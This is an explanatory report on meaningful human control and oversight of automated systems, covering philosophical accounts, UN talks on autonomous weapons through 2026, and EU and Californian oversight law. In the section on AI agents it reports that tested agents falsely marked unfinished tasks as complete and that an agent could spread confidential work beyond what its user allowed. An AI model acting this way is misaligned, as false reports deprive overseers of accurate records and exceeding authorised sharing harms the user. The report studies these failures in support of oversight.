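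Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can count that earlier work towards meaningful human control. If a commander understood the weapon and chose a suitable time and place for it, the strike might meet both their conditions even though the operator added almost nothing. They doubt that commanders can do this reliably. Before launch, a commander would have to judge, among other things, how well the weapon can follow the law in that battlespace, whether staff could deactivate it immediately and whether the enemy could take it over. Requiring these judgements does not give commanders the ability to make them.

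Wood argues that someone who approves a computer's recommendations may have less control than someone who launches an autonomous weapon and can't recall it. One of his examples is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration to tell tanks from cars, but can't tell a tank from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A user who knows this can keep it away from building sites, send it over farmland only at night, limit how long it operates and require several sensors to agree before it fires. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending" because it carries out a plan a person has thought through. A system that recommends targets can be "will-offloading" because the person sees the machine's answer first and may go along with it.

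Wood isn't recommending such weapons in general, and assumes that users act in good faith and that the weapon doesn't learn in the field. The comparison also depends on the battlefield staying roughly as the user expected. If families fled across the fields on tractors that night, nobody could call the weapon back, but an operator with a video feed and eight seconds might have noticed them.

### A brake with nobody watching

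Suppose a driverless shuttle has an automatic brake that stops for people but not for plastic bags. Its engineers tested it in rain and darkness, and one of them knows its limits and accepts responsibility for it, but nobody watches it in service.

For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, this brake can be under meaningful human control because it responds to a reason that its designers and the traffic authorities share, and its behaviour traces back to the engineer. A vehicle that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under control if it runs in a lane that cyclists can't enter. But the tracing condition would fail if the engineers knew the brake was weak at night and expected the shuttle company to allow for it, while the company believed it worked at any hour.

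Sterz and colleagues define oversight as supervision by at least one person, so the brake has no human oversight while it runs, and the manufacturer can't advertise it as overseen. This doesn't make the brake bad, because a supervisor would be too slow to help, as with the fuel injection that Manheim and Homewood describe.

### Does anyone have to be present?

Some critics of autonomous weapons, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, argue that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree because people can control distant effects through technology. They also reject the opposite view that following NATO's targeting procedures would be enough, since the people following them may not understand the weapon.

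Wood calls the demand for direct control over individual attacks a ban in disguise, and says it would outlaw missile defences that armed forces have used for decades. This is a fair objection to the strictest versions of the demand, but Article 36 was more careful in its 2013 paper. It required a person to start an attack, but did not say that anyone must watch until impact. It also acknowledged that ships already had automatic defences, and that people who defended their use pointed to the operator's understanding of the sensors and control over where and how long the systems ran. It complained that British policy set no standard for such limits.

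The four conditions don't strictly require presence either, because Sterz and colleagues count reversing a decision or adjusting the system as influence. The overseer only needs to be able to act before the harm becomes permanent. A refused loan may still be reversible a week later, but a strike must be stopped before impact. Presence is therefore most valuable when circumstances may change in ways nobody planned for and the person has time to notice and respond. When there isn't time, limits set in advance offer more control.

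### How much is enough?

Both accounts describe conditions that a system or person can meet to different degrees, and neither gives a general threshold. Sterz and colleagues say that words such as "sufficient" are deliberately vague, and they leave open how effective oversight must be in a given setting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone must set a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system responds. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts tracking and tracing to scientific research, treats control as a continuum.

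The reply is that the right amount depends on the use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would expect a robot in healthcare to respond more readily to a person's distress than one in a shop. That makes sense, but it also lets a company pick a low standard and then claim to meet it. If the shuttle's brake works in 99.9 per cent of emergencies, a fleet with 10,000 emergencies a year will have ten brake failures. Neither theory establishes whether ten is acceptable. Someone has to decide that before the shuttles go into service, and it shouldn't be the manufacturer alone.

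### Control for safety or for its own sake

Sterz and colleagues value oversight mainly as a way to reduce risk. On this instrumental view, the case for an overseer weakens if the system is safer alone. Suppose a weapon kills five civilians per hundred strikes when it selects its own targets, and eight when a person must approve them. If safety is all that matters, the weapon should select targets without a person's approval.

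Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report a view, held by the Holy See among others, that it is wrong in principle to let a machine control whether someone lives or dies, however good the technology. Article 36 bases its objection on how law works. Commanders must ensure that expected civilian harm isn't excessive compared with the military advantage, but no formula determines what counts as excessive. People have to make a moral judgement, argue about it and choose to comply when they could have done otherwise. Article 36 argues that handing these judgements to machines would change the nature of the law as well as the results of particular attacks.

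Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven address the fear that no human would be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. They draw on compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible even if their actions have ordinary causes. They don't think responsibility depends on a special human power that disappears whenever a machine takes over a task, so they leave open the possibility that future autonomous weapons could be under meaningful control. Wood responds to the same fear by arguing that machines don't decide who dies, because they only execute processes that people set up. Neither reply satisfies someone who believes that a person should never be killed unless another person has considered that particular death.

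This intrinsic objection is strong for the strike and perhaps applies somewhat to the loan, but hardly anyone would want a slower brake so that a human could make the decision. Anyone who requires human control should therefore say why. Better results without a person should count against a requirement based on safety, but they won't settle whether a human ought to decide.

### Whose reasons does the system follow?

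Another objection is that tracking seems to make the human unnecessary. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) accepts that tracking may involve no direct human action, but the system's behaviour must still stem from human intervention somewhere. A critic could reply that "human control" then means only that the machine behaves well. But a well-behaved system that nobody understands or answers for would fail the tracing condition.

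It remains hard to say whose reasons a system is following. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that a system should track reasons that count for or against an action, not whatever motivates someone. But some of these reasons may apply to everyone, such as the fact that an action would prevent suffering, and tracking a reason that everyone has can't show who is responsible for what the system does. Baum and colleagues answer that many reasons come with a role, though they accept that this helps only where someone has such a role. For example, a research leader has duties to her students because she supervises them, so a system that responds to those duties is tracking her reasons.

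*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) argues that both conditions face a problem when the reasons don't settle the choice. If two patients have very different claims to the last hospital bed and neither claim is stronger, software that picks one patient can't be following the balance of reasons.

Wood doubts that control requires tracking. Suppose the owner of an office thermostat sets it to 72°F, forgetting that a colleague whose medical condition could make them ill in a cold room is coming to a meeting. The thermostat can't respond to this moral reason, yet its owner still controls it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a possible answer, because they apply tracking to people and machines together. The owner could have remembered and turned up the heat, so the owner and thermostat together can respond to the reason. This defence works for a simple device that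 someone can adjust before anything goes wrong, but it is less convincing for a system that takes dozens of actions between human decisions.

### Agents that act between instructions

AI agents are such systems, and Baum and colleagues apply tracking to them directly. In their example of the research leader whose agent handles her correspondence, they distinguish proximal from distal reasons. Proximal reasons concern a single action, such as declining a meeting because the slot is taken, while distal reasons are broader plans, values and commitments, such as her duty to her students.

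An agent can respond correctly to every proximal reason and still neglect the distal ones. In their example, it declines various meetings over a week, each time for a good reason. Students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the people it turns away are students. Someone approving each refusal separately wouldn't have noticed this. In the same way, the agent might forward an unpublished manuscript six times, each time for a sensible reason, and so spread the confidential work much further than its user would have allowed.

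A human secretary would learn an employer's priorities by working with her, and the employer could check in conversation whether the secretary understood them. Baum and colleagues argue that neither method is reliable with an AI agent, so their anticipatory oversight relies on written instructions that the person overseeing the agent revises after each review. If she changes the instructions and the agent behaves as before, it isn't tracking her reasons, however carefully she wrote the instructions.

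Current agents may not be able to do this. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which language models handled neatly written ethical cases well but struggled to spot the morally relevant details in messier ones. They also cite a test of live agents that found eleven kinds of failure, including reporting unfinished tasks as complete. False reports are especially serious here because the research leader depends on accurate records to see what went wrong. Baum and colleagues conclude that an organisation should postpone using high-risk agents if it can't make them follow such instructions and leave records that a person can check.

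They also concede that written instructions and scheduled reviews can become empty formalities, and that doing them properly takes a lot of one person's time. Their account covers only cases where a single person is in charge. It doesn't yet cover agents that negotiate with one another for different people, whose priorities may conflict.

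## What have states agreed about human control of weapons?

States agree that people must keep some control over autonomous weapons, but not on how much or at what point. No treaty yet sets rules specifically for these weapons. The closest states have come to a common text is a report calling for "control and human judgment", which an expert group at the United Nations in Geneva adopted in September 2026. On 21 November, after a week-long conference, governments gave the group until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be legally binding.

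An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks its targets without a person approving each attack. Human Rights Watch (2025) describes how someone activates the weapon, its software identifies a target from data such as camera images, radar signatures and heat shapes, and the weapon fires without human review. Nobody is in the loop, though someone may still be on the loop or in command.

### A convention that any member can block

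The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its rules on particular weapons are in five protocols, and supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to add another. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Human Rights Watch (2022), which campaigns for a treaty, argued that the consensus rule and the lack of deadlines made progress under the convention unlikely.

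The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems works out the details. In 2023 the members asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which let states discuss wording without first agreeing that it would become law. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, describes the process in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting. He wrote a draft in 2024, known as the rolling text, and the group revised it over the rest of its 30 days of formal meetings.

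### What the September report contains

The report is dated 4 September 2026, but delegates finished in the early hours of the 5th, after the chair proposed stopping the clock.

It first describes the weapons it covers. In den Bosch explained on the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, that the description depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its makers designed it for. The description seems to exclude a weapon that people send to attack a particular enemy formation they have picked out. It includes a weapon that chooses for itself which targets to attack within a category people have given it, such as tanks.

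The report confirms that international humanitarian law, the law of war, applies to these weapons, and it restricts systems that can't comply with it. It requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance, and says people should be able to understand how a weapon will be used and its likely effects.

Earlier drafts went further. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to provisions that had wide support. The final text no longer refers to ethics or to the design and development of weapons. It also drops the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had told delegates in August that those four requirements helped implement the existing ban on indiscriminate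 attacks. A commander can't judge beforehand what an unpredictable weapon will hit, and investigators may be unable to establish why a weapon hit a particular target if its actions can't be traced.

Some states also accepted the report but limited what their acceptance meant. Turkey, for example, stated that the text creates no new legal obligations and shouldn't lead to a binding treaty. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis, asks in its subtitle whether this was "Consensus Without Agreement".

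### Why states argued about word order

The December 2025 draft (CCW GGE, 2026) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September the phrase had become "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another machine-made transcript, shows why delegates cared about the change in wording.

Israel had objected to the older phrase because it could suggest that a person must control the weapon continuously while it operates. It said people can also exercise judgement when they design the system, plan the mission or decide to activate the weapon. Portugal argued that control must itself be human. The United Kingdom replied that armed forces control their weapons through many measures, only some of which are human actions. On this view, the judgement about whether an attack is lawful is what has to remain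 human. Greece and Canada preferred the old word order but would accept the new one.

Another proposal, on what happens after launch, would have had people "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Singapore said this contradicted the idea of autonomy and couldn't work in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds, too soon for anyone to intervene meaningfully.

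The ICRC took a position between the two. It said that the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. People must be able to anticipate, direct and limit the weapon's effects. This resembles the view of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven that decisions made before an attack can count as control.

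### One drone and a hidden radar

Suppose a commander believes an enemy radar vehicle is hidden in a 40-square-kilometre valley that also contains two villages. She launches a drone that can search the valley for two hours and destroy the first radar vehicle it recognises, without anyone approving the strike. Forty minutes later, an ambulance stops beside the vehicle.

The US defence department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't specify a level. This commander might decide before launch that the drone recognises radars reliably and that the valley is quiet enough, and leave it to fly alone. Another might require a live video feed and an operator who can abort, because of the villages. Both could claim to have used an appropriate level of judgement, and the phrase alone gives an outsider little basis for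 saying that either was wrong.

In the September text, the purpose of control and judgement is compliance with the law. The commander must have reason to think the strike will hit a military target and won't cause excessive civilian harm. If she knows nothing about the traffic in the valley, she can't make that judgement and shouldn't launch. But Turkey and Israel reject any reading that requires constant control, and Canada said people could act before or during an attack. On these readings, a sound judgement before launch is enough, even if nobody can recall the drone when the ambulance arrives.

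The ICRC asks for "meaningful human control", with specific limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes. It doesn't propose figures, so the commander would have to choose them. She might restrict the drone to 6 square kilometres away from the villages, for 20 minutes, with a single strike. It would then have stopped searching before the ambulance came. As a crude measure, area multiplied by time falls from 80 square-kilometre-hours in the original plan to 2 in the limited one. The limits make an accident less likely, but an ambulance could still arrive in the first 20 minutes.

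The ICRC also wants autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as a radar vehicle. A farm lorry that soldiers have borrowed is a military target only because of how they are using it, and they may have returned it to the farmer by the time the drone finds it. The ICRC also recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly. Under these limits, the commander could send the drone after the radar but not after its crew.

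Only the proposal that Singapore criticised would clearly require someone to be able to stop the drone when the ambulance appears. The commander would need an operator on the loop, watching the feed, and a radio link that the enemy couldn't jam. The other wordings can be met if she is in command, even with no operator on the loop.

### The case for leaving the wording flexible

Russia argued at the preparatory meeting that existing law applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that it had heard no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepted that human control is important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to choose the form that control takes. It also said autonomous weapons could reduce harm. A weapon that recognised its target more accurately than a tired soldier might indeed kill fewer civilians, but that would have to be shown for the particular weapon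 and battlefield.

The United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions, according to Jurist, a legal news service. India didn't want rules to stigmatise new technology or hold back legitimate research, and asked for more time to deliberate.

The best argument for flexibility is that the right kind of control depends on the circumstances. A ship that has seconds to shoot down a missile can't wait for someone's approval, but a drone circling over a town for two hours often can. A rule that required the same supervision everywhere would be useless for the ship and might be too weak for the drone. Singapore added that an attack's legality depends on the effects people could expect beforehand, and that perfect prediction isn't required.

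That is a good reason not to require constant supervision, but it doesn't show that limits set in advance should be optional. The crew could restrict the ship's defences to firing at fast objects approaching over open sea, within a fixed distance and only while the crew expects an attack. The ICRC said that its proposed measures reflect existing practice with such weapons, and that their details would vary by case.

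### The case for binding rules

Supporters of a treaty say the laws of war weren't written with automated targeting in mind. Austria warned that without legal clarity, each country would develop its own interpretation. A military could then decide that its weapons had enough human control, and other states would have no agreed standard to cite if they objected.

Calling existing law sufficient also obscures disagreement among states about what it requires. The United Kingdom relied on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which deals with precautions, to explain how commanders should judge an attack. Turkey isn't a party to that protocol, and made clear that it didn't accept the report's wording as a statement of universally binding rules. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes a related change in January 2026, when the chair moved the clause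 on human control from the part of the draft about existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The ICRC says that control over effects isn't a new rule, in which case writing it down should require little change from states that already follow the law.

Whether the measures are compulsory may matter more than the wording of the general phrase. Bangladesh complained that expressions such as "can limit" and "taking into account" risked making safeguards optional. Canada didn't regard the measures as cumulative obligations, because states need to respond to different situations. The ICRC insisted that all of them were a minimum, even those that required only that a user be able to do something. The commander in the valley may skip the time limit only if the measures are optional, in which case she can say she considered it and thought it unnecessary.

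Accountability is another reason for firm rules. Panama argued that human control is needed to establish who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. A binding duty to set limits would help because investigators could ask who chose the 40 square kilometres and why, instead of only whether someone had exercised judgement. It wouldn't settle every case, since a weapon may fail in a way the commander couldn't have foreseen, even if she set reasonable limits.

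Treaty supporters also say time is short. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. According to ABC News, activists say armed drones able to strike independently have already appeared in some conflicts, though not yet on a large scale. Once armed forces depend on such weapons, governments will have more reason to resist limits on them.

A treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and compliance would be hard to check. Inspectors can count landmines in a warehouse, but they can't tell from the outside whether a drone's software waits for a person's approval, and a later update could remove that step. These problems apply even more to voluntary norms.

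### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The September report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested 30 days over two years, with a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). In late October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

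At the conference, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes what then happened to the text. His newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty, and part of his account of the closed meetings relies on what delegates said in the corridors. The changes he lists are specific, though:

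- By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon, a new version proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol", although hardly anyone seemed to know what that was.
- During the night, this became a plain protocol, then an instrument that would presumably be a protocol, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
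- At about two in the morning, the text still said "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions", but it no longer settled whether the instrument would be binding.
- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

Russia reportedly objected to the last two expressions, and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept any negotiations. Russia had also blocked the agenda on the conference's first day. The United States resisted a binding mandate too, but Løvold attributes the final changes to Russia.

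States that negotiate a protocol have already agreed to aim for a treaty, while states that elaborate an instrument may produce a treaty, a political declaration or a list of good practices. The expert group will draft the text in 2027 and 2028 and recommend which form it should take. Both steps need consensus, so a state could spend two years weakening the text and then still refuse to make it binding.

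Officials and campaigners judged the outcome differently. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a significant achievement but conceded that it might be seen as falling short. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, said that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The group at least has a deadline and an agreed set of elements to start from. However, in den Bosch's group met its deadline partly by cutting the passages that would have required the most from governments.

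### The majority's other option

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That figure includes states that hadn't committed themselves. In a narrower count in September, 76 states favoured moving to negotiations, 70 of them members of the convention, according to Human Rights Watch.

Seventy is more than half of 128, which could matter under another of the convention's procedures. Under Article 8, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) explains, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General then asks all members for their views. If at least 65 agree, a negotiating conference must follow, which is also open to countries outside the convention. Panama said in September that this route would be worth exploring.

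Some states that want negotiations might not support it. South Africa called for a clear negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks outside the convention's framework. South Korea wanted all the major states involved because the rules might have little practical effect without them. An Article 8 conference would stay within the convention and could begin without Russia's agreement, but it couldn't make Russia or the United States accept the result.

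## What does the law require of an overseer?

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires almost nothing of an overseer personally. It places its duties on the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Together, they must ensure that the overseer can understand the system, question its output and stop it. An overseer who could do all this but never did would not break either of the Act's two main articles on oversight, although an employment contract or a professional code might require more.

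The EU's data protection law and California's privacy regulations restrict decisions that software makes alone. A person's involvement can put a decision outside these rules, so a business has to know how much involvement is enough.

The AI Act's oversight duties cover only systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as AI in robot-assisted surgery and software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. The duties probably wouldn't apply to an agent that pays refunds for an online shop.

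### What the provider must make possible

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Their oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. This applies particularly to risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements. On the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Johann Laux similarly describes overseers as sometimes the last line of defence.

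The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which reproduces the text as of July 2026, lists five things that overseers must be able to do. An example from a non-binding guide to the article by Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) shows what they involve. A fault in a smart insulin pump produces wrong blood readings, and the system proposes the wrong dose.

- **Understand and monitor.** Overseers must know what the system can and can't do, and be able to detect malfunctions. A doctor who sees only the proposed dose can't tell that the device is faulty. She needs the readings too, and must know what a fault looks like.
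- **Stay aware of automation bias.** This is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. After 200 sensible doses, the doctor may have stopped looking at the readings.
- **Interpret the output.** If the pump displays "90 per cent", she must know whether this refers to the quality of the reading or the chance that the dose is right.
- **Disregard it.** Overseers must be free, in any particular situation, to leave the system unused or to override or reverse its output. Nobody can take back an injected dose, so with a pump the doctor has to be able to refuse it beforehand.
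- **Stop the system.** A stop button or similar procedure must bring it to a halt in a safe state. A pump that simply switched off could leave a patient without insulin, so its safe state might be a fixed background dose.

The requirement on automation bias is the least demanding, because the provider only has to enable overseers to remain aware of it. A warning on the screen might satisfy the requirement, but people who know about a bias can still have it. Experiments are a better guide than the law to what reduces the bias.

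All five abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight as a whole must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. That flexibility makes sense, since software that scores exams doesn't need an emergency stop that works within a second. But it also lets the provider be the first to decide how much oversight its own product needs.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks can stop more false matches. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts 20 out of 100 false matches. About four will get past both checkers if their mistakes are unrelated, but all 20 will if the second checker always accepts the first one's answer.

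EU or national law can waive this double check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. A false match in these areas can do great harm, for example by leading to an arrest.

### What the deployer must supply

The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

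These requirements overlap with the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out. Competence and training help overseers recognise a risk, and authority lets them act on it. But Article 26 doesn't mention their motivation to act. The loan officer whose bonus shrinks with every override could be competent, trained and fully authorised, and still have a reason not to intervene. To object, a regulator would probably have to argue that the bank, by punishing overrides, isn't giving its overseers the necessary support.

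The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend the system's use. An overseer who reports a serious fault can therefore trigger legal duties for the whole organisation. An employer must tell its workers before it uses a high-risk system on them. Deployers must also inform people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them.

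Both articles apply when the provider leaves part of the oversight to the deployer. Article 14 lets the provider build safeguards into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A pump manufacturer could build in an alarm for implausible readings or instruct hospitals to have a nurse compare the readings with a blood test twice a day. A hospital that ignores that instruction is responsible for the failure, but the manufacturer is responsible if the pump needs a safeguard and it provides neither.

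Article 14 offers some protection against a provider that might try to solve every problem with an instruction, because any measure left to the deployer must be appropriate for the deployer to implement. For example, a pump manufacturer could easily tell hospitals to have a specialist approve each dose, but that would be useless if the pump gives hundreds of small doses a day.

### Later dates and missing standards

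None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply to stand-alone systems in listed fields from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, lists employment among the fields in the 2027 group. An insulin pump would probably belong to the 2028 group.

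Some systems will remain exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. An employer might buy CV-sorting software in 2029 that its maker was not required to design for human oversight. Software that its maker often reworks is less likely to keep the exemption.

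The omnibus also softened a more general duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly. Now they must take measures to support its development. Article 26's separate requirement that overseers be competent and trained is more demanding.

The main official reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. The AI Act presumes that a system complies with its requirements if it follows harmonised standards, which are technical specifications the EU has recognised for this purpose. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management.

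prEN 18229-1, the draft standard that covers human oversight, was still in development when AESIA issued its guide in December 2025, and a different one was published in October 2026. Laux said on the podcast that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was also far from finishing a standard on oversight. The omnibus leaves it to the Commission to have standards, guidance or other support ready in time.

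Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the EU has only given itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes. Someone who thinks the Act demands too little could make a similar complaint about Article 14, because having another 16 months won't by itself make clear what effective oversight is.

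### When does a decision count as human?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. One exception is when the person has explicitly consented, but even then they can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

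The article doesn't define "solely", so a company could have an employee confirm every result and argue that a human made the decision. The SCHUFA judgment weakens that argument, because the court counted a credit score as an automated decision even though banks formally made the loan decisions. The same reasoning could apply to a firm that scores job applicants for employers.

California's regulations define human involvement more precisely. *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025), a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, quotes their three requirements. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the software's output to make the decision, must analyse that output along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

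If a reviewer meets all these conditions, the software doesn't count as "automated decisionmaking technology". If not, the business has extra duties when it uses the software for a significant decision about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. It must assess the risks, tell people beforehand, generally let them opt out, and explain on request how the software reached its result. Businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions by 1 January 2027, eleven months before the first high-risk duties apply in the EU.

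An early draft of the definition also covered software that "substantially facilitates" human decisions. The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed it to software that replaces or substantially replaces those decisions, to focus on higher-risk uses and simplify compliance, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. The agency also removed a passage in its risk assessment rules about evaluating the need for human involvement.

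People objected from both sides. One commenter on the earlier draft wrote to the California Privacy Protection Agency that "automated decisionmaking" was a European term for decisions based solely on automated processing, so the state had no right to regulate anything else. The agency later replied to a similar comment that the California statute doesn't limit its authority to "solely" automated decisions.

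Critics of the narrower version feared that businesses could now escape the rules by appointing a token reviewer. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* records that some of them said businesses had already done this to avoid a New York City law on hiring software. The agency replied that its test depends on what the reviewer does, and that a business can't simply certify itself as exempt.

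The incentives therefore differ. In California and under Article 22, a business can avoid duties by properly involving a person. Adding a reviewer doesn't exempt it from Article 14 of the AI Act, because that article exists to make the reviewer effective. The Act also covers software that only makes recommendations.

### Six hundred applications for one job

Suppose that all the rules already apply, and that a company hires accountants in Paris and Los Angeles using the same software in both offices. Each vacancy attracts 600 applications. The software scores them and proposes interviewing 30 people and rejecting 570. The emails go out once a recruiter confirms the list.

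In one version, the recruiter is an untrained new assistant. He sees only names and scores and has half an hour, or three seconds per applicant. He is allowed to change the list, but he doesn't know what the scores mean and analyses nothing, so he fails the Californian test. Applicants in Paris could argue that the software alone had rejected them, since his click added nothing. The company would also breach Article 26 by assigning oversight to someone without the necessary competence or training.

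A data analyst might notice that the software marks people down for career breaks and read the affected applications, but have no power to change the results. Only the head of finance can do that, and he signs whatever the software proposes. California's test appears to require the same reviewer to do the analysis and have the authority to change the result, so neither of them would meet it. Article 26 has a similar effect, because the company has assigned oversight to someone who can't act on what she finds.

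The job could instead go to an experienced recruiter who has trained on the software, can see what lowered each score and is allowed to change any result. She reads the 30 applications proposed for interview, the 60 just below the cut-off and a random 30 from the rest. At five minutes each, that takes ten hours. This could be good oversight under the AI Act, because she has a fair chance of spotting patterns in the software's mistakes, and the Act doesn't generally require a person to check every output.

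But she never looked at 480 of the rejected applicants. California's test concerns the decision about a particular person, so those 480 rejections may well count as decisions without human involvement. The agency kept the wording after commenters asked it not to require a review of each individual result, though it said that reviewers don't have to analyse "all" information. The 480 applicants would have a similar argument under the GDPR.

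Reading all 600 applications would take her 50 hours. If she considered each one properly, she would probably satisfy California's test, and the decisions would no longer be solely automated under the GDPR. The company could still break the AI Act by failing to keep logs or to tell applicants that it was using the software. The software's provider could also break the Act by giving her no way to stop the software.

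California also offers an option that takes less staff time. The company doesn't have to let people opt out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer, who must understand the output, consider what the applicant sends in and have the power to change the decision. If 24 of the 480 appeal and each case takes 15 minutes, the reviewer needs six hours. A separate exception for hiring requires, among other things, that the software works for the company's purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Under either exception, the company must still tell applicants about the software and explain its results to those who ask. Appeals work well for applicants who suspect a mistake, but most rejected applicants have little reason to suspect one.

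### How long, how accurate and who checks

None of these rules sets a minimum time per decision. Commenters in California asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources, as well as authority. Some also wanted guidelines on how many tasks a reviewer takes on. The agency replied that analysing the output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it. The AI Act's "necessary support" would presumably include time. A regulator could use either phrase against a company that allows three seconds per applicant, but neither helps an employer choose between two minutes and five.

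The rules don't set an acceptable error rate either. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 40 accountants and the recruiter reinstates 24 of them. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but doesn't say how to decide whether 24 out of 40 is enough. California's test covers what reviewers know, what they examine and what they may change, so a recruiter could pass it and still miss all 40 mistakes. One number would be hard to put in a general law, because an error rate that is tolerable in hiring could be deadly in insulin dosing, and because an employer rarely finds out which rejected applicants would have done the job well. There are good reasons to leave it out, but without any target, a company can call almost any performance effective.

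Neither Articles 14 and 26 nor the Californian test requires an overseer to hold a certificate. The employer decides whether its own recruiter is competent, and an authority may review that decision later. Laux points out that doctors who check an AI system's recommendations are already highly trained in medicine, but many other people who review AI output work in fields that need no licence. Even a medical licence is little evidence that its holder understands how the software fails.

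Laux worries that standards will turn oversight into a checklist. A company could hand its overseer two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, then tick a box to show that it had instructed them. Someone would have to test the overseer afterwards to find out whether the instructions worked. Laux would like researchers to evaluate every such policy before anyone relies on it, but accepts that this is slow and expensive, and that businesses may not wait. According to Laux, studies show that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and this added trust is harmful if the human is ineffective.

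More broadly, Laux proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers may fail. Democracies already have elections, courts and auditors because any official might make mistakes or abuse power. The AI Act's double check on biometric matches rests on the same assumption, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires a deployer to test its overseers.

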